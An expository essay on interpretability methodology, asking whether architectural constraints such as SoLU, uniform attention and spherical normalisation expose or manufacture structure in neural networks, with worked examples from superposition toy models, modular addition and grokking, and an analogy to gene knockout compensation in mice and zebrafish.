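$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

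An active feature thus contributes 1 to its own output and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ to each of the others. When it is active alone, the ReLU removes the two negative values and the reconstruction is perfect. Errors occur only when features coincide:

| Active features | Probability | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857375 | Correct | 0 |
| One | 0.135375 | Correct | 0 |
| Two | 0.007125 | ½ for each active feature, 0 for the other | 0.5 |
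| Three | 0.000125 | 0 for all three | 3 |

The expected squared error is $0.007125 \times 0.5 + 0.000125 \times 3 = 0.0039375$, or about 0.0039.

If a constraint allows each unit to store only one feature, the network stores two features without error but has no room for the third. If it always outputs 0 for the missing feature, its error is 1 whenever that feature is active, so the expected error is 0.05. The best constant output, 0.05, lowers this only to $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. Both errors are at least 12 times that of the triangle.

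The constrained network is very easy to read because each of its two units represents one feature. An unconstrained network that has learned the triangle instead stores three features, and switching on the third by itself produces exactly the right output. Its first unit responds to all three features and its second to two of them. Changing the axes would not give each feature its own axis, because three directions 120 degrees apart cannot lie along two perpendicular axes. The constraint therefore manufactured the one-feature-per-unit structure seen in the first network.

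The structure would not be manufactured for every dataset. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active. The triangle's expected error is then $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. The constrained network drops a feature and outputs its best guess for it, so its expected error is $p(1-p)$. The two errors are equal at $p = \tfrac{1}{3}$, and dropping a feature is better above that. The same constraint can therefore yield a true description when features are common and a false one when they are rare.

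A slightly weaker constraint limits each feature to one unit but lets a unit store more than one feature. The network can then place two features at opposite ends of one unit, as 1 and $-1$, and give the other unit to the third. Interference occurs only when both features in the shared unit are active, so the expected error is $2p^2 = 0.005$, still close to the triangle's 0.0039. Yet someone reading this network would conclude that one feature has a unit to itself and the other two are a pair, while the unconstrained network represents all three in the same way. A small increase in error is therefore weak evidence that a constraint has left the structure unchanged.

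These comparisons concern the best layouts, which training may not reach. Elhage and colleagues expected the equilateral triangle to be the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. They also found networks with two hidden dimensions surprisingly hard to train, so they fit each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Some standard runs might end up with an opposed pair instead of a triangle, and if enough did, the pairing would count as selected.

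Adding a third unit lets the network hold one feature in each unit and make no errors. Its list of features is also correct for the two-unit standard network, although its layout isn't. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks noisily simulate larger, much sparser ones. If they are right, a wide enough constrained network might expose the features of a narrower standard network, and a bridge (a trained map between the two networks' activations) could help to check this. Imposing the constraint without the extra width is more likely to lose some of those features.

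### Softmax linear units

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, was an early attempt to make large language models readable by changing their architecture. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, then working mostly at Anthropic, used it to replace the activation function in the MLP blocks:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

where softmax exponentiates every entry of a vector and divides each result by their sum. The entries therefore compete, and large ones suppress small ones. Take two vectors of the same length. SoLU turns $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ into roughly $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, but it turns $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ into $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. A feature that has a neuron to itself keeps nearly all its strength, and one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters. Training thus has a reason to line features up with neurons.

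On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as standard ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a LayerNorm straight after the SoLU. A LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed average and spread. At every size they tried, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the SoLU models with LayerNorm matched standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large.

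To measure readability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from a standard one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, the rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, raters marked about 35 per cent of neurons interpretable in the standard models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models, a difference too large to be chance. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent. That 9-point gap is about one standard error, so SoLU may not have made the largest model any more interpretable.

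To check which part of the change was responsible, Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two models, so the activation function probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The estimate is rough because it rests on another 60 neurons.

The LayerNorm also complicates what SoLU does. Because it rescales its input to a standard size, multiplying the whole input by a positive number makes no difference to its output. Softmax divides every entry by the same sum, so that division cancels:

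$$\text{LN}(x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot \exp(x)).$$

The LayerNorm cancels the division in SoLU's softmax, so a network that used $x \cdot \exp(x)$ instead would compute exactly the same function. But the raters saw the activations before the LayerNorm, where the division still affects which passages activate a neuron most strongly. Part of SoLU is therefore an intervention on the network and part is a choice about where and on what scale to read it, and the ratings don't separate the two.

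The cancellation also lets spread-out features through. SoLU shrinks them, but the LayerNorm enlarges them again if no stronger feature is active at the time. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models contained two tiers of features, one aligned with neurons and easy to see, the other spread across small activations and harder to study than in a standard model. One of them tested this by sorting about a thousand examples, taken from before and after the LayerNorm, for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Examples unrelated to those words were much more common after the LayerNorm, especially where the neuron was only weakly active. The test covered one neuron and the sorting wasn't blind, but the result fits their suspicion. They warned that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood every feature.

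They have since lost some confidence in the ratings too. The strongest activations show whether a neuron has one meaning when it is highly active, but later experiments made them doubt that this reveals much about its weaker activations, at least in a network designed to make the strong ones clean. They thought the other features were hidden in those weaker activations.

The SoLU ratings support a claim about training and reading combined, namely that in models of up to 40 layers this architecture makes more neurons readable at high activation. Elhage and colleagues also make the stronger claim that it makes some previously uninterpretable features interpretable, which assumes that the standard models had the same features. Their examples include three early-layer neurons that each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch and Afrikaans) and ignored the English word.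 Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with such early layers in standard models.

These features are plausibly exposed, because any model that predicts both German and English well has to distinguish a German article from an English verb. But a standard model might make the distinction with several overlapping directions and no single one for German "die". To show exposure, someone would have to find the corresponding direction in a standard model and check that the model uses it. The ratings compare how many neurons are readable in each model, and those numbers could differ whether or not the two models shared any features.

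The drop and recovery in performance are another kind of evidence. If standard networks rely on superposition, blocking it should lower their performance and allowing it again should raise it, and both happened. Elhage and colleagues called this circumstantial evidence for superposition, which seems fair. But they originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and improve optimisation, and it may have helped for those reasons as well.

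### The baseline problem

Designers choose standard architectures for performance and convenience, but those choices can also create or select structure, so standard networks aren't a neutral reference point. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this about their own baseline, which differed from GPT-3 in several details, such as how it encoded positions. They couldn't rule out that other choices would have made the models readable without SoLU, or that SoLU worked only in combination with some of the choices they made.

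Saurez and colleagues make the stronger claim that the linear features researchers find in transformers are a consequence of the architecture. They start from the fact that attention copies information with linear maps and that the final scores also come from one. Suppose such a map extracts a feature from the activations $h$ by computing $w^\top h$ for some fixed vector $w$. If two contexts express the same value of the feature, $w^\top h$ must be the same in both, so the difference between their activations must be perpendicular to $w$. The readout therefore uses the same direction in every context.

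This is correct, but the theorem covers only features that a linear readout can already extract, and for those the existence of a fixed direction nearly restates the premise. It does not establish which features a network handles in this way. Saurez and colleagues note that it may not hold for features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the matching of queries and keys that determines where a head attends. They also discuss a rival explanation by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear structure to the training objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

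Saurez and colleagues' experiment with an MLP readout bears on this disagreement. If gradient descent always led to linear structure, removing the linear readout should have made no difference, but the circular arrangement of numbers then appeared in only some runs. The usual linear readout therefore looks like a constraint that selects the circle from the solutions a network could reach. However, they rely on earlier research with standard transformers for the linear case, so this isn't a clean comparison of how often the circle appears under each readout.

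All three labels therefore depend on the baseline. The same linear feature can be exposed relative to today's transformers and selected relative to a wider class of networks. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to understand today's models, but it is a problem for a researcher who treats the feature as a fact about language, or about how any neural network would have to represent language.

A standard architecture can also manufacture structure. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. They multiplied its matrices to get virtual weights, which describe how one component directly affects another through the stream. When the model is completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has reached "IN", the largest direct weight from that token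 favours "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues attribute this to the narrow stream. If the weight for each pair of tokens could be set separately, there would be no reason for this one to be large, but here thousands of tokens must share 256 dimensions, and improving one connection disturbs others. The triangle has the same defect on a smaller scale. Its three features are independent, yet each reduces the others' outputs by half a unit because there are only two dimensions to hold them. With a third dimension, those connections could be zero.

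A constrained network without connections like the one from "IN" to "utions" would be cleaner, and it might better describe how words follow one another. It would still describe the standard network poorly, because the standard network has that connection and relies on other paths to outweigh it. The idea of a sparse network hidden inside a dense one can lead readers to confuse a description of language with a description of the standard network.

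Turner and colleagues also tried to recover such a sparse network by discarding virtual weights that had little effect on the output. Removing 70 per cent of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 (the training loss was about 3.3). But the model has roughly 331 million virtual weights, so around 100 million remained, compared with 2.9 million ordinary parameters. In a random sample of virtual weights, nearly half lowered the loss on average. If the model contains a small, readable network, it doesn't show up when the model is described using tokens and the features that Turner and colleagues extracted. They think a better set of components might reveal one, but at present that is a hope. Someone who finds a sparse circuit in a constrained network therefore can't assume that a standard network has a matching circuit obscured by noise.

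### Pinned and free readouts

Since every architecture specifies something, it helps to ask how much of a finding the designer put there. Oskin distinguishes pinned readouts, which force the quantity of interest into a vocabulary fixed in advance, from free readouts, in which each channel's meaning is learned during training. The design whose heads collapsed to a constant was pinned to the model's vocabulary, so its output was readable whatever the heads learned. According to Oskin, the pinning also made it easy to lower the loss during training by reproducing each token's overall frequency, which a constant output can do.

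Oskin's successful designs constrain the value inside each head and leave the output matrix free. Each channel learns what to detect during training, so its content could in principle tell us something about standard networks. One channel in layer 6 (of 12, numbered from 0) responded most to "body", "mind", "love", "point" and "idea", and another to words such as "businesses" and "taxes". About half of the channels Oskin examined were this easy to name.

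The headline figure of 44 to 62 per cent selective channels depends heavily on the training recipe. A channel counts as selective if its value varies enough between tokens and lies within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on more than half of them. One of the two training pressures directly rewards the second property. It is a penalty proportional to $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the value, so it is largest at $v = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and zero at 0 and 1. In one design, in which half the heads combined pairs of detectors by a logical operation, the selective share was 60 per cent with the sparsity pressure alone, 44 per cent with this penalty alone and 38 per cent with both. With both, many channels were so rarely active that they counted as constant. Oskin says that the measure is undefined for ordinary heads, whose values have no upper or lower limit, so there is no $q_0$ to compare the share with.

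When a network mixes both kinds of readout, the parts of a finding need separate treatment. Oskin also built a model whose MLP blocks contain some units that scan the preceding text and others that can only combine two detectors, as "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit that promotes superlatives turned out to be "A and not B", where both A and B respond to determiners, such as "the" and "my". According to Oskin, a conventional block hides this computation completely.

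The designer fixed the logical form in advance, although the word "hides" suggests that it was exposed. Every unit of that type has to compute one of the two operations, whatever the data or seed, so finding one of them there is no evidence that a conventional block does the same. The designer did not specify determiners as the inputs, but did supply the operation applied to them.

A standard network provides some evidence about the unit's effect, though not about its logical form. Oskin gave a conventional model the same prompt, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and it also completed "it was the" with "worst". It had a unit in layer 10 that promoted superlatives and one in layer 11 that promoted words such as "hell", "dead" and "crime". The constrained model had its main superlative unit in layer 11 and a unit in layer 8 that promoted negations such as "not" and "instead". Both models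 therefore used a unit that promotes superlatives. Nobody specified this in either model, so it is a reasonable candidate for exposed structure, although the evidence comes from one prompt and one run of each model. The second units differ, so an account of how the constrained model arrives at "worst" would be partly wrong about the conventional one.

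## Modular addition, where a constraint changes the algorithm

Oskin's two models were hard to compare because nobody knows how a language model should arrive at "worst". Modular addition, in which sums wrap round at some number $p$, is much easier to study. With $p = 59$ there are 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. They can also write its candidate mechanisms as formulas. They have trained networks on this task with a constraint whose strength they can adjust, to see at what strength the mechanism changes.

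### How a network adds with waves

Small networks often learn a circular arrangement for such problems, in which $a$ is the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is how many places apart consecutive numbers lie. The network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score such as $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. Sums larger than $p$ need no special treatment because they go round the circle again.

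On one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong one. With $p = 59$, the scores are 1 and 0.994. A transformer therefore adds on several circles at once, each with its own frequency, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one circle usually scores much lower on another. One network learned the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If all three circles count equally, the right answer scores 3 in total and the best wrong one scores 1.94.

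### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways of getting from these circles to the scores. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in a transformer, adds the two angles:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the combined angle, using $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
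3. Compare that point with the point for each $c$, which gives the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The second step multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values.

The pizza algorithm avoids this multiplication:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}, \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$.
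3. Double the midpoint's angle using absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and compare the result with each $c$. The score is about $\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and doubling either 2 or 8 also gives 4 modulo 12. An MLP block can easily compute the absolute values, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

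Unlike the clock, the pizza separates sums poorly when the two numbers being added lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. No two numbers lie exactly opposite each other when $p$ is odd, but with $p = 59$ the extra factor in the score can still fall to about 0.03. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers nearly opposite on one are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

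### From uniform to learned attention

Zhong and colleagues first compared two one-layer transformers. One had the usual learned attention, and the other was constrained by its architecture to uniform attention, which gives every position the same fixed weight. Two measures distinguished the networks.

*Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the two input vectors. It is close to 1 if small changes to either input have the same effect, which is true of the pizza algorithm but generally not of the clock algorithm. The network with uniform attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99, and the one with learned attention had 0.33.

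*Distance irrelevance* is the average standard deviation of the network's scores for correct answers among questions with the same $a - b$, divided by the standard deviation of those scores over all questions. A low value means that the score depends heavily on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 with uniform attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

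After reducing the uniform-attention network to one circle, Zhong and colleagues also found that the pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75.4 per cent for the clock formula. The clock formula supposedly describes the wrong algorithm but still fits fairly well, so a good fit on its own is weak evidence for a mechanism.

They then made the constraint adjustable. If $M$ is a head's matrix of attention weights and $J$ is a matrix of ones, the altered head uses

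$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary attention and $\alpha = 0$ gives uniform attention. In networks 128 units wide, low values of $\alpha$ mostly produced pizzas and high values mostly produced clocks. The switch does not occur at a single value. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 512, the boundary between pizzas and clocks moved to higher $\alpha$ in wider networks, along an almost straight line. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less.

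These results cover only part of what the networks learned. Zhong and colleagues compared only networks that answered every held-out question correctly and arranged their numbers in circles. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks used circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

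Suppose a researcher used uniform attention to simplify the network, found the pizza algorithm, and concluded that transformers add this way. The conclusion would be wrong for many standard networks of that width. Accuracy would not reveal the error, because clock and pizza networks both answered every held-out question correctly.

The constraint on attention favors the pizza algorithm but is not necessary for it. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks 1,024 wide with ordinary attention, and after several tries they got one that used the pizza algorithm, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Width therefore also helps determine which algorithm a network learns, and a narrow standard network may be a poor guide to a wide one. A partly trained network may also be a poor guide to a fully trained one, since in a run with full attention, a pizza-like pattern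 appeared early and then gradually faded.

Part of the pizza algorithm also came from the designer. Under uniform attention, everything after the first step receives only the sum of the two input vectors, apart from one skip connection. The network therefore has to respond almost equally to changes in either input. Its high gradient symmetricity is mostly a consequence of the architecture, while the circles and their frequencies came from training.

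### The reply that both are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, one can add modulo 15 by working modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. If the answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it belongs to the group 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. If it also leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, it belongs to the group 4, 9 and 14. The answer must be 14, because no other number is in both groups.

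A prime such as 59 cannot be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. A neuron with frequency $f$ responds when the answer is in what they call an approximate coset, a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Several neurons with different frequencies together give one answer a clearly higher score than the others.

They support this with experiments on both kinds of transformer and on plain MLPs, one to four layers deep. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. In most settings, replacing neurons with fitted waves did not lower accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and MLPs. At modulus 66, which has factors,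 all the architectures tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact groups.

The unity that McCracken and colleagues find comes partly from their definition of approximate cosets. They note in their proof that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about these cosets, so the substantive findings are that the neurons are sinusoidal and that a few frequencies are enough. They also compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network that programmers can implement with different data structures. By their account, very different clock and pizza circuits could compute the same features. Their reply therefore accepts the difference that Zhong and colleagues reported but places it at a lower level than the abstract algorithm.

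A second paper from largely the same group goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that uniform and learned attention produce nearly the same circuit. Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles of the two inputs, and suppose that a neuron's two waves have the same phase $\phi$. Then its input is

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

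Every such neuron depends on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The inputs to these neurons form a flat disc when plotted together. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on all four sines and cosines, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring.

Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs under both uniform and learned attention. They also compared where neurons were most active, using a statistical distance between distributions. The distance between uniform and learned attention was 0.024, while an MLP that added the two input vectors was 0.097 from uniform attention and 0.124 from learned attention. Networks that received the two vectors side by side formed a torus instead. Making attention uniform therefore changed the geometry very little, although other architectural changes can alter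 it.

They trained their networks differently from Zhong and colleagues, with twice as many MLP neurons as the usual 512 and much weaker weight decay (a pressure that shrinks the weights during training). The disc is not specific to that setup, because it also appeared in a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released, and it explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in both. So "clock" seems to be a poor description of the first layer even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as one.

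That doesn't rule out the earlier differences, because Zhong and colleagues measured gradients and final scores, not the inputs to the first layer of neurons, and a small share of the variance can still affect the output. The question also remains open in the literature. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites clock and pizza as alternative algorithms for the same task, alongside the claim that one framework unifies them.

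### The level of a mechanism claim

Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" depends on how much detail the description includes. For modular addition, the answers look like this:

| Level of description | Do uniform and learned attention agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers to every question | Yes, if both networks are fully accurate |
| General strategy: a few frequencies jointly single out the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
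| Geometry of the inputs to the first layer of neurons | Very nearly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Dependence of gradients and scores on the two inputs | Often not at width 128, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Particular frequencies | Not in general, since these vary between runs |

Uniform attention therefore exposes the use of a few frequencies and also selects the pizza algorithm. A claim that a constraint exposes something is incomplete without the level at which the constrained and unconstrained networks are supposed to match.

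The right level of detail depends on what someone wants to predict. The general strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs, but predicting which questions a network gets wrong after losing most of its circles takes more detail. Reduced to one circle, the pizza network failed completely at certain values of $a - b$, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a - b$. That difference cannot be predicted from the abstract algorithm, because it is the same for both networks.

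Agreement also becomes easier to find as the description becomes coarser. At the top level it is guaranteed, because any two fully accurate networks give the same answers. McCracken and colleagues call the solution their networks share "computational-level", a term from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation. But Marr's computational level covers only which problem the network solves, and their findings about waves and frequencies belong at the level of the algorithm. If researchers choose the level after comparing the networks, they can nearly always find one at which the constraint appears to have exposed something.

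### Two constraints and the delay before generalisation

Modular addition is also a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether architectural constraints shorten the delay. The networks were one-layer transformers trained on 30 per cent of the possible questions in addition modulo 113, with ten random seeds for each design.

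The first constraint rescales the residual stream to length 1 before each block and again after each addition, so the network can store information only in the stream's direction. The output weights also have length 1, which limits the size of the scores. Without weight decay, these spherical networks generalised after an average of 2,480 epochs (passes through the training data). Standard networks with LayerNorm took 54,160. Every spherical run generalised within 3,200 epochs, while every standard run took at least 32,800. Training and test accuracy rose together in the spherical networks, with no separate period of memorisation.

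The size of the effect depends on the other settings. At a learning rate six times higher, the averages were 820 and 7,800 epochs, which reduced the gap from about 22 times to under 10. The constraint is also fat-handed, since it changes both the residual stream and the output. Yildirim partly separated the two changes by rescaling only the output weights of a standard network, which still showed a long delay. On modular multiplication, every network had the rescaled output, and the spherical ones still reached 95 per cent test accuracy about 13 times sooner (2,200 epochs against 28,220).

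The second constraint is uniform attention. All ten LayerNorm networks trained this way reached perfect test accuracy within 20,000 epochs. The evidence that they avoided the delay is weaker, because the results for all ten seeds include only peak accuracy and the published training curves come from one seed. Yildirim also changed an optimiser setting for these runs, so they are not exactly comparable to the networks with learned attention.

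As a negative control, Yildirim used $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements as input and must output the result of combining them. Unlike in addition, order matters, and earlier research suggests that successful networks solve the task by sorting rearrangements into discrete groups. If the spherical constraint simply made training easier, it should have helped on this task too. All 20 spherical runs memorised the training set but failed to generalise within 100,000 epochs. Of the 20 standard runs, 16 generalised, after about 39,000 epochs on average.

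This is good evidence against a general improvement in training. It is weaker evidence for Yildirim's explanation that the sphere suits the circular structure of modular arithmetic but not the structure of $S_5$, because a constraint that fixes the sum of absolute values instead of the length also failed on $S_5$. Limiting the size of the stream may be harmful there whatever the geometry.

The $S_5$ results also undermine part of the explanation for uniform attention. Yildirim writes that uniform attention forces the network to ignore the order of its inputs, which suits addition. But standard networks with uniform attention reached about 99 per cent test accuracy on $S_5$. Only about 6 per cent of pairs in $S_5$ give the same result in both orders, so a network that ignored order could get at most about 53 per cent of pairs right. These networks must therefore have received information about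 order in some other way.

Yildirim's account of the mechanism has a similar problem, because the pizzas that Zhong and colleagues studied generalised perfectly, and uniform attention made them more common. Yildirim treats the pizza as a solution that relies on memorisation and presents the two constraints as ways to remove the freedom that allows such solutions. To check what the networks had learned, Yildirim kept only their five strongest frequencies, and successful designs retained over 99 per cent accuracy. This shows that these networks all rely on a few frequencies, but it doesn't show whether they are clocks or pizzas, since both would pass the test.

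None of this undermines the main result, which concerns how an architecture affects training. The epoch at which a network generalises takes the place of the mechanism $m$ in the formula for $\Delta$. Anyone can read that epoch from either network's test accuracy, so the comparison doesn't require detecting a mechanism in networks that are hard to interpret. The finding that the constraint shortened the delay before generalisation would hold even if the spherical networks added numbers in a way no standard network does.

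Yildirim also treats the constraint as a measuring instrument, suggesting that its failure can reveal the structure of a task. On this view, the spherical networks' failure on $S_5$ indicates that the task's solution does not lie on a circle. One could check this interpretation by examining the standard networks that solved $S_5$, but not the spherical networks, because they never found a solution.

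## The knockout analogy and the problem of compensation

Networks with uniform attention can add perfectly, but that doesn't rule out standard networks using learned attention to add. Geneticists have the same problem when they disable a gene and the animal turns out healthy.

### What a knockout shows

A gene knockout is an animal in which researchers have disabled a particular gene. In mice, they usually alter the gene in embryonic stem cells, use those cells to produce mice that can pass on the alteration, and then breed these carriers with each other. On average, a quarter of the offspring have no working copy of the gene. The researchers compare these mutants with siblings that have working copies and attribute any difference to the disabled gene.

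Gerlai (2016), in *Gene Targeting Using Homologous Recombination in Embryonic Stem Cells*, recalls that knockouts seemed a great advance on drug studies because they seemed to remove the uncertainty about whether a drug was affecting the brain through something other than its intended target. In Woodward's terms, a knockout seemed to satisfy M2.

The comparison is evidence about how mice develop without the gene. If the mutants lack some tissue, mice need the gene to make it, at least under those conditions. If the mutants have the tissue, mice can make it without the gene. The second result doesn't establish that the gene has no role in ordinary mice, because other genes may have made up for its loss in the mutants, which biologists call compensation.

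### MyoD and Myf-5

MyoD, Myf-5, MRF4 and myogenin form a family of four genes that control muscle development. Any of the four, when forced to stay active, can turn many other types of cell into muscle (Weintraub, 1993, *The MyoD family and myogenesis*). One would therefore expect a mouse without MyoD to have serious trouble making muscle.

*Inactivation of MyoD in mice leads to up-regulation of the myogenic HLH* (Rudnicki, Braun and colleagues, 1992) reported that mice without MyoD survived and were fertile. Their muscles looked normal under the microscope and contained normal levels of muscle-specific messenger RNA, the copies of genes from which cells make proteins.

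The one difference was that the mutants had more Myf-5 messenger RNA than normal after birth. In ordinary embryos, Myf-5 activity falls sharply on day 12 of gestation, just as MyoD messenger RNA first appears. Rudnicki and colleagues took this to mean that MyoD represses Myf-5, and that removing MyoD lifts the repression.

Mice without Myf-5 also had apparently normal muscle. To test whether each gene was compensating for the loss of the other, Rudnicki, Schnegelsberg and colleagues (1993), in *MyoD or Myf-5 is required for the formation of skeletal muscle*, bred double knockout mice, which lacked both genes. The mice were born alive but had no skeletal muscle. They could not move and died soon after birth. The single knockouts had shown only that mice can form muscle with one of the two genes missing, as long as they have the other.

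The double knockout doesn't show how the compensation works. One proposal was that mice have two populations of muscle-forming cells, only one of which depends on Myf-5, and that the other expands when needed. Alternatively, the same cells could use MyoD when Myf-5 is missing. *Evolution of Somite Compartmentalization* describes an experiment that helps to distinguish these possibilities, in which researchers engineered mice so that any cell that switched on Myf-5 would produce diphtheria toxin and die. MyoD could not make up for the loss of these cells, which suggests that the two proteins substitute for each other within the same cells. Compensation also depends on the species, since zebrafish without MyoD die even when their Myf-5 is intact.

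MyoD has its own role in muscle regeneration. Megeney, Kablar and colleagues (1996), in *MyoD is required for myogenic stem cell function in adult skeletal muscle*, crossed the mutants with mice that model Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which muscle keeps breaking down. The offspring with both defects had much worse muscle disease and died early. Muscle without MyoD also regenerated poorly after injury. The 1992 mutants looked normal partly because nobody had yet tested them under conditions in which the loss of MyoD mattered.

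### When mutants do better than knockdowns

A knockout animal lacks the gene from conception, so its development has time to adjust. A knockdown briefly reduces the gene's activity. In zebrafish, researchers often do this by injecting embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to the gene's messenger RNA and interferes with its use. Knockdowns frequently cause severe defects even when knockouts of the same gene cause mild ones or none.

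The best-known case is *egfl7*, a gene involved in the growth of blood vessels. The mismatch could have arisen because the morpholino was toxic and the gene mattered little. *Genotype to Phenotype* describes how Rossi and colleagues tested this by comparing *egfl7* mutants with knockdown embryos. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reports that they found compensation in the mutants but not in the knockdowns. The healthy mutants were therefore poor evidence that the gene was unimportant.

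A mismatch alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* reports, for example, that *dpy30* mutants had no obvious defect in blood cell development, although published knockdowns did. Either the mutants compensated or the knockdowns had side effects.

Giving the knockdown to mutants can separate a morpholino's intended effect from its toxicity. The mutants have little or none of the gene's product left to lose, so harm through the intended target should be smaller in them, while harm from toxicity should be just as great. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* used this test on a gene whose knockdown stunted developing arteries while its knockout did not. The morpholino dose was too low to significantly activate *p53*, whose activation is a common sign of toxicity.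 The injected mutants grew significantly longer arteries than injected embryos with one or two working copies of the gene, so toxicity couldn't explain all of the original mismatch.

Research on the cause of compensation has made knockouts harder to interpret. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of this research, many mutations introduce a premature stop signal into the messenger RNA. The cell destroys the faulty RNA, and this decay, rather than the absence of the protein, helps to activate related genes. A mutation that prevented the cell from making any RNA from the gene would remove the same protein but should not set off this response. Two knockouts of the same gene can therefore have different effects, depending on how researchers disabled it. The review also reports that in some cases older fish show the response and younger ones don't.

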